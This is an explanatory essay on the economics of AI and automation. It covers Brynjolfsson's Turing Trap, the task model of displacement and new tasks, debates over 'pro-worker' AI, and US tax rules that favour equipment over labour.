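# The Turing Trap and the Economic Case for Pro-Worker AI

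## What the Turing Trap is and why automation may be overbuilt

The Turing Trap is a situation in which people whose labour is no longer needed have also lost the economic and political power to improve their position. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson named it after Alan Turing, the mathematician who asked in 1950 whether a machine could imitate a person well enough for its answers to pass as human. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that engineers, companies and governments have too strong an incentive to build AI that imitates people, and so replaces them, and too weak an incentive to build AI that extends what people can do. He expects both kinds to make society richer, but is concerned about who will be able to insist on a share.

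The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson hold the related view that the direction of technology is a choice, that markets make that choice badly, and that policy can change it. Critics doubt that anyone can steer technology, that anyone needs to, or that there is still time.

### Substitutes, complements and the labour share

Automation means using a machine or software to do a task that people did before. Augmentation means using technology to help people do more, or things they could not do before, while they stay necessary to the work. Brynjolfsson gives the example of a bulldozer. An employer will pay much more for a worker who drives one than for a worker with a shovel.

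Economists call two inputs to production substitutes if more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if more of one makes the other more valuable. A robot cashier is a substitute for a human cashier, while a bulldozer is a complement to its driver.

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. If a factory adds £100 of value to its materials and pays £60 of that in wages, its labour share is 60 percent. Wages can rise while the labour share falls if capital owners' income rises faster. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) report in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that the labour share in American manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. Across the whole American economy it fell less, from 58 to 52 percent. They associate both declines with automation.

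Brynjolfsson criticizes the focus on human-like AI, meaning AI built to match human abilities. He avoids "human-level" because it puts all intelligence on a single scale, perhaps with people at the top. But a 1970s pocket calculator is better at multiplication than anyone, and chimpanzees are better than people at short-term memory. He wants engineers to spend less effort copying abilities people already have and more on supplying abilities people lack.

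### From thinking partners to a race

Computer scientists had that wish long before economists took up the subject. The psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer did the clerical work in between. Licklider contrasted this with the large information systems of his day, whose operators mostly did the tasks that engineers had been unable to automate. He conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future, and said the partnership could last 10 years or 500 before then.

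In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart defined the aim of augmentation as raising a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, including some that had seemed insoluble. He gave the example of an architect designing a hillside building on a three-foot screen. A computer "clerk" draws the views and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, but the architect decides what to build.

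In a 2011 e-book, Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then colleagues at MIT, examined why American companies had resumed buying equipment but not hiring after the recession of 2007 to 2009. Their short summary of the e-book, *Race Against The Machine* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2012), blamed much of this on digital technology advancing faster than skills and institutions. They advised people to race with machines instead of against them. Entrepreneurs would invent organisations that combined cheap computing with mid-skilled workers, and schools would teach what computers lacked, such as creativity and leadership. This advice depended on some abilities remaining unique to humans, but machines had already gained one that economists thought they would not. They noted that Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had given driving in traffic as an example of a task nobody could automate, and Google had since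 built a driverless car.

Their second book, *The Second Machine Age*, followed in 2014. It sorted the effects of digital technology into "bounty", meaning more and cheaper goods, and "spread", meaning wider gaps in wealth and income. In an interview for WBUR's *Will Smarter Computers Lead To A Better World?* (2014), Brynjolfsson was already worried that some new machines replaced human minds, whereas earlier ones had tended to complement them. He still wanted workers, firms and institutions to adapt faster. Meyer and Sveikauskas, economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reviewed the book in *Smart machines and the future U.S. workforce* (2015) and found its policy advice mostly standard for economic growth: better-paid teachers, research funding, better roads and more skilled immigration.

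The earlier works treat the pace of technology as given and ask how everyone else can keep up. The 2022 essay argues that incentives shape which technologies get built, and that because those incentives are lopsided, a society can end up with too much of one kind and too little of another. It also adds an account of power to explain why a bad distribution of income might be impossible to repair later.

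### How the trap closes

In the Turing Trap account, a worker whom a firm cannot do without can usually negotiate higher pay and can also gain a say in how the firm runs. If a machine can do the same task, the worker can no longer bargain by threatening to leave, and more of the gain goes to the people who own or design the machine.

For most of history, the knowledge an economy depended on was held in people's heads. One person can hold only a small fraction of what even a medium-sized business needs, so knowledge stayed dispersed, along with the power that came with it. Nor can anyone buy all of another person's knowledge, because no one can learn everything that person knows and the law offers no way to transfer ownership of it. Once a company turns that knowledge into software, it can own the knowledge, sell it and gather it in one place.

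Brynjolfsson bases this step on the theory of incomplete contracts, which the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore set out in papers published in 1986 and 1990. No contract can cover everything that might happen between an employer and an employee. When something comes up that it doesn't cover, the two sides have to bargain, and whoever controls an asset needed for production can threaten to withhold it.

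Suppose a technician and a firm together produce £100 a day. Without her the firm would make £10, and without the firm she could earn £30 elsewhere, so working together gains them £60. If they split that gain evenly, each gets £30 on top of what they could make alone, which leaves her with £60 and the firm with £40. Now suppose the firm records how she diagnoses faults and builds software that does much of that work, so that it could make £60 without her. Together they still produce £100, but working together now gains them only £10, and an even split leaves her with £35 and the firm with £65. She is as good at her job as before, but she earns less because the firm now owns software that can do most of what it used to need her for.

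Brynjolfsson writes that power can become concentrated when knowledge can be owned, but he does not claim that it must. Much depends on who owns the software, because a program that anyone may copy spreads knowledge around.

An unequal distribution of wealth becomes a trap because concentrated wealth tends to bring political influence. A fully automated economy could in principle share its output with everybody, but people living on those transfers would have no bargaining power if the owners of the technology decided to cut them. Brynjolfsson cites free trade as a warning. Economists had proposed that countries open their markets, let total income grow and compensate the workers who lost out, but the winners gained power and dropped the compensation.

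Much of the argument depends on this last link, which has the least evidence. The trade story shows that compensation can fail, but not that it must. Pensioners in many democracies have kept large transfers for decades without offering any labour, though they do have votes and working relatives. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) makes the related complaint that talk of a trap obscures the possibility of democratic control over the technology. Brynjolfsson would presumably answer that concentrated wealth erodes that control. Neither offers a way to tell how much concentration of wealth a democracy can withstand.

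### Clay pots and horse-drawn carts

Brynjolfsson also claims that augmentation creates more value than automation, regardless of who gets that value. He asks readers to imagine that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines 3,500 years ago that could do every job Greeks did at the time. The machines would herd sheep, make pots, weave tunics, repair carts, burn incense and chant over the sick.

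If machines took over the ancient Greeks' work, labour productivity (output divided by hours worked) would soar towards infinity as hours fell towards zero. The Greeks would have all the leisure and pottery they wanted. They would still die of the same diseases, because automating a healer's chanting would not produce modern medicine. On this view, most of the value that economies have added since ancient times came from goods and services that did not exist then.

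Brynjolfsson reads the more than tenfold growth in median wages since 1820 as a sign that technology has mostly augmented people. Jet engines, for example, let each airline pilot carry far more passengers, and demand for flights grew so much that the number of pilots still rose. About 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Brynjolfsson adds that the pattern is not guaranteed to continue.

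The thought experiment shows that copying existing tasks has a ceiling, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that new goods need people to make them. A diagram in the essay shows the tasks that machines could take over as a region inside the tasks that humans can do, and surrounds both with a larger region of new tasks that humans can do with machines' help. It has no region for new tasks that machines do alone, which is the region that matters most if AI comes to do nearly all work. The experiment also leaves out what the Greeks might have done with their free time, which some of them would surely have spent studying medicine.

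A second example, Amazon, has a different weakness. Brynjolfsson writes that Jeff Bezos could have saved a little money by putting robot cashiers into existing bookshops, but Amazon instead reinvented bookselling, with a vastly larger selection, customer reviews and ordering at any hour. Gonçalves asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and whether the machines in its warehouses augment the workers or the workers augment the machines. The objection is fair, because the gains Brynjolfsson lists go to customers. The example supports his claim that reinvention is worth more than swapping in a robot, but not his claim that augmented workers keep their power. Acemoglu and colleagues put the number of jobs Amazon created between 2000 and 2024 at more than 1.5 million, most of them in warehousing and delivery. The work paid little because it needed little scarce know-how,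 and automation now threatens many of the same jobs.

### Why engineers, managers and governments lean towards automation

According to Brynjolfsson, technologists spent decades trying to build machines that could do what philosophers said no computer ever would, such as master chess, recognise speech or write poems. These tasks made good research projects. A professor choosing a task for a graduate student can be sure that copying a human ability is possible and useful, since people already do it, but has no such assurance about a task that nobody has ever performed. Imitating people also carried more prestige. The field called the attempt to match the human mind "strong AI" and the building of machines that help people "weak AI", and the second label did not attract ambitious researchers.

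Gonçalves thinks Turing gets too much of the blame. Turing's paper was a thought experiment about what digital computers could do, and the early AI researchers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky never considered running the test. The economic incentive to imitate human work is also much older than computing. In the nineteenth century, knitting frames made cloth that ordinary buyers could not tell from a craftsman's. If that is right, Brynjolfsson's proposal to replace the Turing test with benchmarks that reward going beyond human abilities would change less than he hopes, because the commercial incentives would remain.

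Managers have practical reasons to prefer automation. They can use a machine for one existing task without changing the rest of the business, then compare the result with the old way of working. Labour is the largest cost in almost every company, and cutting a cost is often easier than finding new customers. Many investors also like "scalable" businesses, which often means ones that can grow without hiring. Yet Brynjolfsson thinks managers underestimate how hard automation is. Reading mammograms is one of 27 tasks in a radiologist's job, and when Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock examined 950 occupations in 2018, they found none in which machine learning could do every task. That study predates today's language models, so it is better evidence of how jobs combine tasks than of what software can now do.

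Governments add to the bias toward automation by taxing labour more heavily than equipment. Companies also train too few workers because trained staff may take their new skills to a competitor, and workers often lack the cash or credit to pay for the training themselves.

Competition will not necessarily correct this. Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, market prices lead to an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Those conditions fail when inventions change what an economy can produce or when a decision harms outsiders, and AI involves both. An employer who automates a job counts the wage saved but not the alcoholism, crime and opioid abuse that can follow when a community loses its work.

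### Why firms might automate even when it does not pay

Acemoglu and colleagues look for the failure inside firms and AI developers. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They ask why companies don't buy more of this technology, since it should also raise profits.

Firms may automate too much partly because some workers earn more than they could anywhere else, an excess economists call a rent. Say a worker earns £40 an hour in a job, could earn and produce £25 an hour elsewhere, and faces a machine that does the same work for £35. The firm installs the machine because it saves £5 an hour, but the worker loses £15. Society is £10 an hour worse off, because it spends £35 of resources to free a worker who produces only £25 elsewhere. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have found evidence that firms aim automation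 at tasks with high rents, and that this reduces workers' earnings. Managers in conflict with a union have a further motive to automate, because it makes them less dependent on the union's members.

Developers also have reasons to favor automation. The leading AI companies know how to build automation software and sell it to large businesses, and start-ups that build on their platforms or sell to them tend to favor automation too. A tool that makes workers more expert may take years to develop, while automation products are already available to sell.

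Beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, may also lead to too much automation. Many people in the field treat AGI as the highest goal they could pursue, and that shapes where research money goes. A firm that expects AGI within a few years also has little reason to invest in tools for employees it does not plan to keep. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues doubted that AGI was close.

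Some of these explanations are stronger than others. If better tools for workers are just immature, or customers have not yet asked for them, the market should catch up, as the three economists acknowledge. They also concede that such tools may be technically infeasible or less profitable, in which case there is no market failure to explain. The rent argument is harder to dismiss, because the firm gains from the wasteful choice and has no reason to reverse it.

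Nobody knows how far AI investment leans towards automation. Acemoglu and colleagues write that "no authoritative estimates exist", and they rely on anecdotal evidence and what they call an informal assessment. There are respectable reasons to expect too much automation, but no one has measured the excess.

### Steering without slowing down

Brynjolfsson wants to remove or reverse the extra incentives for automation without slowing technology, and he welcomes machines taking over dangerous, dull and dirty work. He also accepts that most technologies both augment and replace workers, and that the outcome depends a great deal on how people deploy them.

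That concession is awkward for a theory built on the difference between the two. Gonçalves calls the distinction vague, under-tested and only weakly justified by economic history. Saying that the knitting frame augmented its operator overlooks the several workers it put out of a living. Similarly, a bulldozer's driver earns more, but the men with shovels lose their jobs. Even a clear case of augmentation can put people out of work for a while, the economist Michael Spence (2022) noted in the same issue of *Daedalus* as Brynjolfsson's essay, because new skills take time to learn, new production systems take time to install, and demand may not rise as soon as productivity does.

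Whether a tool is pro-worker depends on more than its technology. Empowerment Companion guides custodial workers at a social enterprise through their cleaning jobs and uses computer vision to check the results. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two tools use similar technology, but they count only the first as potentially pro-worker because the employers have different aims. They admit that they cannot predict which design will prevail.

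It therefore seems safer to apply the distinction to a particular use of a machine than to the machine itself, by asking whether the employer needs more or less of the workers' knowledge once the tool is in place. No official can answer that in advance for every invention, so Brynjolfsson prefers broad incentives to rules that ban or require particular technologies. Such incentives would influence thousands of separate decisions, much as a carbon tax does.

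## When new technology raises wages and when it lowers them

A machine that replaces some workers can still raise pay across the economy, and a tool that helps workers do more can lower what they earn. Economists in this debate explain both results with the task model, which treats production as a list of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines at any given time. Making a smartphone, for example, takes design, chip-making, assembly, quality checks, advertising and delivery.

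### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people to do it. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who developed the modern form of the model, call this the displacement effect. But automation also has a productivity effect. Firms automate to cut costs, and a firm with lower costs can lower its prices, sell more and hire more people for the tasks that machines have not taken. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo add a reinstatement effect, which occurs when a technology creates tasks that people do better than machines. In the model, these new tasks always raise both the demand for labour and the labour share.

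In the simplest model, the average wage equals the labour share times output, divided by the number of workers. When that share shrinks, pay rises only if output per worker grows by more than enough to offset the decline. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives the same relationship in a fuller model, where the change in wages is the rise in output per worker minus the fall in the labour share.

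An example with invented numbers shows how demanding that condition is. Suppose an economy has 100 equally weighted tasks, people do 60 of them, and output per worker is £50,000. The labour share is 60 percent and the average wage is £30,000. Machines then take over ten of the human tasks, which cuts the labour share to 50 percent. Output per worker must now rise by 20 percent, to £60,000, to keep the average wage at £30,000. If output per worker rises by 5 percent, to £52,500, the average wage falls by 12.5 percent, to £26,250. If it rises by 30 percent, to £65,000, the average wage rises by about 8 percent, to £32,500.

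Now suppose ten new tasks for people replace ten old ones that machines used to do. People again do 60 of the 100 tasks, and the labour share returns to 60 percent. Even with only 5 percent growth, the average wage is £31,500.

This arithmetic gives an average, and it assumes that everyone who loses a task finds other work. Automation usually affects particular groups, who then compete for other people's tasks and push down pay there too. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses American data from 1980 to 2016 and divides workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the country. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 percent relative to other groups, while 10 percent more new tasks was associated with a relative gain of 8.5 percent. Together, automation and new tasks account for 67 to 84 percent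 of the change in wage gaps between groups.

Those losses are relative, so a group's pay can rise even as it falls behind that of other groups. A comparison between groups cannot measure how much automation raised pay for everybody. Estimating that effect requires a further model with more assumptions.

New tasks are also hard to count. Economists look for job titles that have recently appeared in census records, but their counts disagree about whether new work became more or less common during the 1990s. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports one series in which job titles added during the 1980s made up 3.8 percent of labour in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s made up 11.4 percent in 2000. The economist Jeffrey Lin, using a different catalogue of titles, found that new work fell from 8.2 percent of employment in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000.

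### So-so automation

In the task model, a machine that is only slightly more productive than the workers it replaces is worse for workers than one that is far more productive. Both displace the same people, but only the far more productive machine makes the economy much richer. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the slightly better machines "so-so" technology, and the usual examples are self-service checkouts and automated telephone menus.

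If a task makes up a tenth of a firm's costs, a machine that does it 5 percent more cheaply than a worker lowers total costs by half of one percent, while one that does it 90 percent more cheaply lowers them by 9 percent. With the first machine, workers lose the task and there is almost no productivity effect to compensate them.

This also shows why the 20 percent growth in the earlier illustration would be hard to achieve. Even if machines did the ten tasks for free, the immediate saving would be only the 10 percent of costs that those tasks had accounted for. The rest of the growth would have to come from new investment or from using far more of whatever had become cheap.

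Acemoglu and Restrepo applied this reasoning to AI in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019). They argued that developers could use AI either to automate more tasks or to create new ones, for example in teaching and health care, and that the industry was concentrating on automation. In *Automation and New Tasks*, they attribute three decades of slower US employment growth to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. The slower productivity growth matters for their case because highly productive automation should have made productivity grow faster.

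The paper predates today's language models, and the "so-so" label fits some uses of AI much better than others. It fits a chatbot that handles complaints badly, but not a system that writes most of a company's software at a small fraction of the old cost, although that system may displace more people.

### The productivity bandwagon

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson used a thousand years of history to dispute what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages. They argued that ordinary people benefited only when technology created work for them and they had enough power to claim a share of the gains. The book ends with a programme for redirecting technology.

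Their medieval example is farming. Better ploughs, crop rotation and mills raised what European land could produce, but peasants stayed poor while lords and the Church took the surplus, some of which went into cathedrals. An older explanation for the peasants' poverty, from Thomas Malthus, is that when food became more plentiful, the population grew until there was little more per head than before. Wages rose sharply after the Black Death killed a large part of the workforce, which fits Malthus's explanation well but also fits the idea that scarce workers can bargain. The medieval evidence therefore shows that higher productivity can fail to raise wages, but not that the power of lords was the main reason.

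When machines took over cotton spinning, yarn became cheap and employers needed more handloom weavers, so for a while automation in one trade helped workers in another. Then the power loom automated weaving as well. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he later changed his mind.

Accounts of the weavers' losses range from about half to three-quarters, mainly because they use different measures and end dates. The primary source, Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), reports that the weavers' real wages (adjusted for prices) more than halved between 1806 and 1820. The Wire's *What Happens to the Weavers* reports that average cash pay fell from 240 pence a week to less than 100 over the same years. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach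 us about technology and work* (2026) follows the decline further, to about a quarter of the peak in real terms, and notes that hundreds of thousands of weavers stayed in the trade regardless. Acemoglu and colleagues, citing the 2024 article, give a fall of two-thirds "in the early decades of the 19th century".

Handloom weavers' pay collapsed, but how much of the collapse the power loom caused is less certain. By the usual estimates, Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, compared with about 240,000 handloom weavers. Much of the early fall must have had other causes, such as the slump after the Napoleonic Wars and the influx of newcomers, who could learn plain weaving easily. Power looms better explain the later decline and why the trade never recovered.

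Historians also disagree about what happened to everyone else. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that British workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. But in 1998 Charles Feinstein estimated that the standard of living of working-class families improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Acemoglu and Johnson's account depends on figures close to Feinstein's. If Lindert and Williamson were right, productivity gains were slow to raise wages and weavers suffered, but most workers benefited within a generation.

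Pay did eventually rise, but the reason is disputed. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute most of the rise to new tasks in railways, technical factory work, and clerical and accounting jobs. They give a similar explanation for the period from 1940 to 1980, when machines took over much factory and office work but new skilled jobs appeared in the same places, such as operating numerically controlled machine tools. *Power and Progress* also credits strong unions. Schooling was spreading fast too, and the evidence does not clearly separate the effects of these causes.

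After 1980, most new work appeared in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often required a degree, while automation kept eliminating factory and clerical jobs. A machinist who lost a job in 1990 gained little from the growing demand for consultants. Labour's share of income can therefore recover even if displaced workers never make up their losses.

Rich countries automate more than poor ones, yet labour receives a larger share of their income. In 2020 labour's share was 60.5 percent in Northern America and 43.4 percent in Northern Africa. This also counts against the view that automation steadily reduces labour's share. Something in rich economies keeps offsetting automation, plausibly the creation of new tasks, though rich and poor countries differ in many other ways.

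### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

The 2026 paper on pro-worker AI builds on the task model by examining what happens to expertise, meaning know-how that a valuable task requires and few people have. Both conditions matter for pay. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in the United States a crossing guard earns about $40,000 a year and a controller about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training.

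To show how technology changes the value of expertise, the paper describes three hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, watches through a helmet camera and tells the wearer exactly what to do, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane. Airlines would have no reason to keep paying for certified mechanics, whose wages would fall even if the airlines hired more people.

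The AMT Assistant, named after the mechanics' job title, needs a trained user. The mechanic uploads photographs and diagnostic data, and the software suggests tests, fills in paperwork and helps with rare faults the mechanic could not have handled before. It also lets junior mechanics do some of the work that only veterans used to do, which benefits the juniors but may not benefit the veterans.

AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that work yet, so the newcomers compete with almost nobody.

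The three tools illustrate part of a longer classification, which has five kinds of technology.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | Up or down | Little change | Depends |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Little change | Depends |
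| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| New-task-creating | Fibre optics and occupancy sensors, which need new wiring skills | Up | Up | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling | Clip-on blood oxygen meter that replaces a laboratory test | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Unclear | Depends |

An electric cable stripper lets electricians work faster, but it can also lower their earnings. Suppose an electrician wires ten sockets a day at £20 each and earns £200. With the stripper, she wires fifteen. If every electrician buys one and competition pushes the price per socket down to £12, she earns £180. If customers wanted enough extra wiring to keep the price at £15, she would earn £225.

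New tasks avoid this problem because they add to the work people need to do, which is why the paper calls only new-task technologies unambiguously pro-worker. Erik Brynjolfsson's term "augmentation" therefore covers two kinds of technology that can push wages in opposite directions. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo make the same point and advise against using "augmenting" for every technology that works alongside people.

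The effect of automation on workers can also depend on which task it removes. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which automated the typing, but struck in 2023 partly because AI threatened to automate writing the stories.

### Opening skilled work to more people

David Autor is more hopeful about expertise-levelling than the table suggests. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he argued that earlier computers made information easy to get, which enriched the professionals who knew how to make decisions with it. In his view, AI can also help with the decisions, so people with some training but no elite degree could do part of the work now done by doctors, lawyers and software engineers. His example is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with extra training who diagnoses patients and prescribes drugs.

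Autor's hope depends on workers' knowledge remaining necessary, with software supporting a nurse's judgement rather than replacing it. It also depends on the rules about which workers may do which tasks, and the American Medical Association has for decades resisted giving nurse practitioners wider powers. If the software keeps improving, the AMT Assistant may end up automating the work it now supports.

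University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) go further in *The Turing Transformation*, arguing that plain automation can have the same effect. They start from a small model that Acemoglu had used to show how AI might harm workers, and change one assumption so that most workers lack the scarce skill. A product needs two tasks, a hard one that only skilled workers do well and an easy one that anyone can do. Before AI, firms hire only skilled workers, who do both.

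Suppose, using invented numbers that fit the model, that one skilled worker produces £100 a day and, being scarce, earns up to that much. Two unskilled workers earn £40 each elsewhere. Software then takes over the hard task, and each of the three can produce £130 a day, or £78 after the £52 cost of the software. If firms compete for workers until wages equal that £78, the skilled worker loses up to £22 and the other two gain £38 each. Total pay rises from at most £180 to £234, even though the software automates a human skill and creates no new tasks. If everyone had been skilled to begin with, adoption would have cut their pay from as much as £100 to £78, with no unskilled workers to benefit.

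London's taxi drivers study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and digital maps gave the same ability to anyone with a phone. The taxi drivers' wages fell, while millions of people elsewhere who could drive but not navigate found work through Uber and Lyft. "One worker's automation is another's augmentation," Agrawal and colleagues write. They conclude that policymakers should judge technologies by their outcomes and focus less on whether an engineer set out to copy a human skill.

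The model shows that automation can help most workers, but this result depends heavily on two assumptions. In the illustration, the price stays the same even though output rises from £100 to £390, and the software costs a fixed £52. The unskilled workers would accept any earnings above £40, so a software company with no competitors could charge nearly £90 and keep almost all the gain. The model leaves out this possibility, which is Brynjolfsson's worry about who owns the knowledge.

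### Whether a tool can be pro-worker at all

Joshua Gans, one of the three Toronto economists, has also criticized the definition of pro-worker technology itself, which requires a tool both to expand abilities and to raise the value of expertise. Gans points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people an ability makes that ability less scarce. Education has the same effect. When few people could read, those people had a large economic advantage, which mass schooling ended. By the logic of the 2026 paper, schooling would not count as unambiguously pro-worker, and Gans doubts that the three economists who wrote it believe that.

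They come closest to a reply when they discuss ride-hailing. They do not count it as pro-worker, because it turned drivers' knowledge into a commodity and brought in many new competitors. By their calculation, American taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 67 percent of the average worker's income in 2000 and 55 percent in 2018. Some of that fall may reflect more part-time driving. But a technology that is not pro-worker can still be worth having. They readily grant that passengers gained from ride-hailing, and that the new drivers, who now far outnumber the old ones, evidently preferred this work to their alternatives.

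That answers the charge that they oppose spreading skills, and they recommend looser occupational licensing, which would spread them further. But if ride-hailing helped far more workers than it hurt, a reader might reasonably ask why a category called "pro-worker" excludes it because of incumbents' losses. A more neutral name, such as "new-task technology", would describe the same category without suggesting that other technologies are bad for workers.

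Gans prefers to start with a market failure, as economists did with pollution, and then ask which technologies it distorts. The argument about workers' rents is an attempt to do this, but he finds it hard to connect such failures to the promotion of particular tools.

Karthik Tadepalli objects in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (2026) that no tool has a fixed effect on workers. He argues that the effect depends on how much more people buy when something becomes cheaper. Fertiliser makes every farmhand more productive without automating anything, but people do not eat much more when food is cheap, so farms need fewer hands. Cash machines automated part of a bank teller's job, yet they increased the demand for branches and therefore for tellers. Then the iPhone made mobile banking possible, customers stopped visiting branches and tellers' jobs disappeared, although nobody designed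 the phone to imitate a teller.

The fertiliser example is largely consistent with the task model, which already predicts that labour-augmenting technology can reduce wages when demand is weak. The same is true of the electrician with the cable stripper. The iPhone is harder to fit because it surely created new tasks, such as app development, but also eliminated jobs in an industry its designers were probably not thinking about. The model predicts that new tasks raise total demand for labour, but it does not predict that any particular occupation will be protected, which people could easily assume from the term "pro-worker".

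It is also hard to tell in advance which tools will create new tasks. The US patent office has an AI search tool that finds earlier inventions resembling a new application in seconds, where the previous tool took hours. If examiners use the time saved to make deeper comparisons that were impossible before, the tool has created a new task. If they only do the old job faster, it may just save labour. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker. Tadepalli replies that whether it is pro-worker depends on whether the office responds by hiring fewer examiners, which no committee awarding a research grant for such a tool could know.

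## Taxes, public spending and other ways to steer AI

Brynjolfsson compares two hypothetical companies that each use AI to earn $1 billion in profit. One employs a thousand people and the other employs nobody. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but the government collects far more from the first because it also pays payroll taxes and its workers pay income tax.

The comparison exaggerates somewhat. The first company pays wages on top of the billion, so it creates more income and would bring in more tax even if the rates were equal. The tax rates are better evidence. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term gains from selling assets. Owners can also postpone tax on a gain until they sell, and if they die first, nobody ever pays income tax on it.

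### The tax gap between workers and machines

Unequal taxes on workers and machines can lead a firm to make a wasteful choice. Suppose a worker costs 100 before tax and an equally productive machine costs 105. A 30 percent tax raises the worker's cost to 130, while a 5 percent tax raises the machine's to about 110. The firm buys the machine even though it costs more before tax, and would do so at any pre-tax cost below about 124.

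In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated effective tax rates, the rates people and firms actually pay after deductions and allowances. For labour, they started with a payroll tax of 15.3 percent and an average income tax of about 10 percent, then adjusted for benefits such as health insurance, which workers value at less than they cost. This gave 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent including the welfare payments people lose when they take a job. For capital, they combined corporate tax, taxes on shareholders and lenders, and depreciation allowances, which let a firm deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profit. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s, and to 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

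"Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" applies the tax rates of 25.5 percent on labour and 10 percent on capital to a version of the task model in which labour market frictions keep employment too low. The best rates in that model are about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital. Switching to them would shrink the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent and raise employment by 4.02 percent. The welfare gain would be much smaller, equivalent to 0.38 percent more consumption, because people who take jobs give up time they also value.

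These results depend on how strongly saving and work respond to taxes. A tax does more damage when people can easily avoid it by saving or working less. The model assumes that capital responds slightly less than labour. In comments published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick pointed to estimates of capital's response that are about ten times the model's assumption or more, which would favour a much lower tax on capital. He was more confident in the direction of the findings than in their size.

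Other critics deny that the tax code favours machines much. ITIF (2020), a technology think tank in Washington, rejected the comparison of tax rates and opposed any rise in taxes on machinery. Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, pointed out that firms already deduct wages in the year they pay them, so full expensing, which lets them deduct the whole cost of a machine at once, treats the two alike. This is true of the tax on company profits, but employing a worker also incurs payroll tax and income tax on the wages, which using a machine does not. Watson's point is a good reason to close that gap by cutting taxes on labour and leaving expensing unchanged.

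Congress has since widened the gap. The 2017 reform allowed full expensing only temporarily, and by 2025 firms could immediately deduct just 40 percent of the cost of equipment. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 made full expensing permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that this cut the effective corporate rate on new equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 percent, and on prepackaged software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent. Firms could already deduct staff training costs immediately, so the law also ended a tax advantage training had over software.

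The effect on investment is probably small. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the new expensing rules lowered the cost of using business assets by 2.3 percent, which implies about 1.4 percent more investment. Capital taxes fall on the return an asset earns, which is a small part of what it costs to use. Suppose a £100 machine loses £14 of its value each year and must earn its investors £4.30, roughly the averages in the 2020 study. A 5 percent tax on the return adds about 23p to the yearly cost of £18.30, and a 30 percent tax adds about £1.84, or a tenth. On these figures, the machine in the first illustration would still cost about 116 at a 30 percent rate, against 130 for the worker. Equal headline tax rates on the machine and the worker would therefore not make the firm hire, and a cut in payroll tax would do more to encourage hiring.

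### Robot taxes

Taxing workers and machines equally would remove an advantage that machines now have. A robot tax would go further by taxing machines that replace people more heavily than other equipment. Bill Gates popularised the idea in 2017, when he suggested that a robot doing a worker's job should be taxed at a similar level to the worker.

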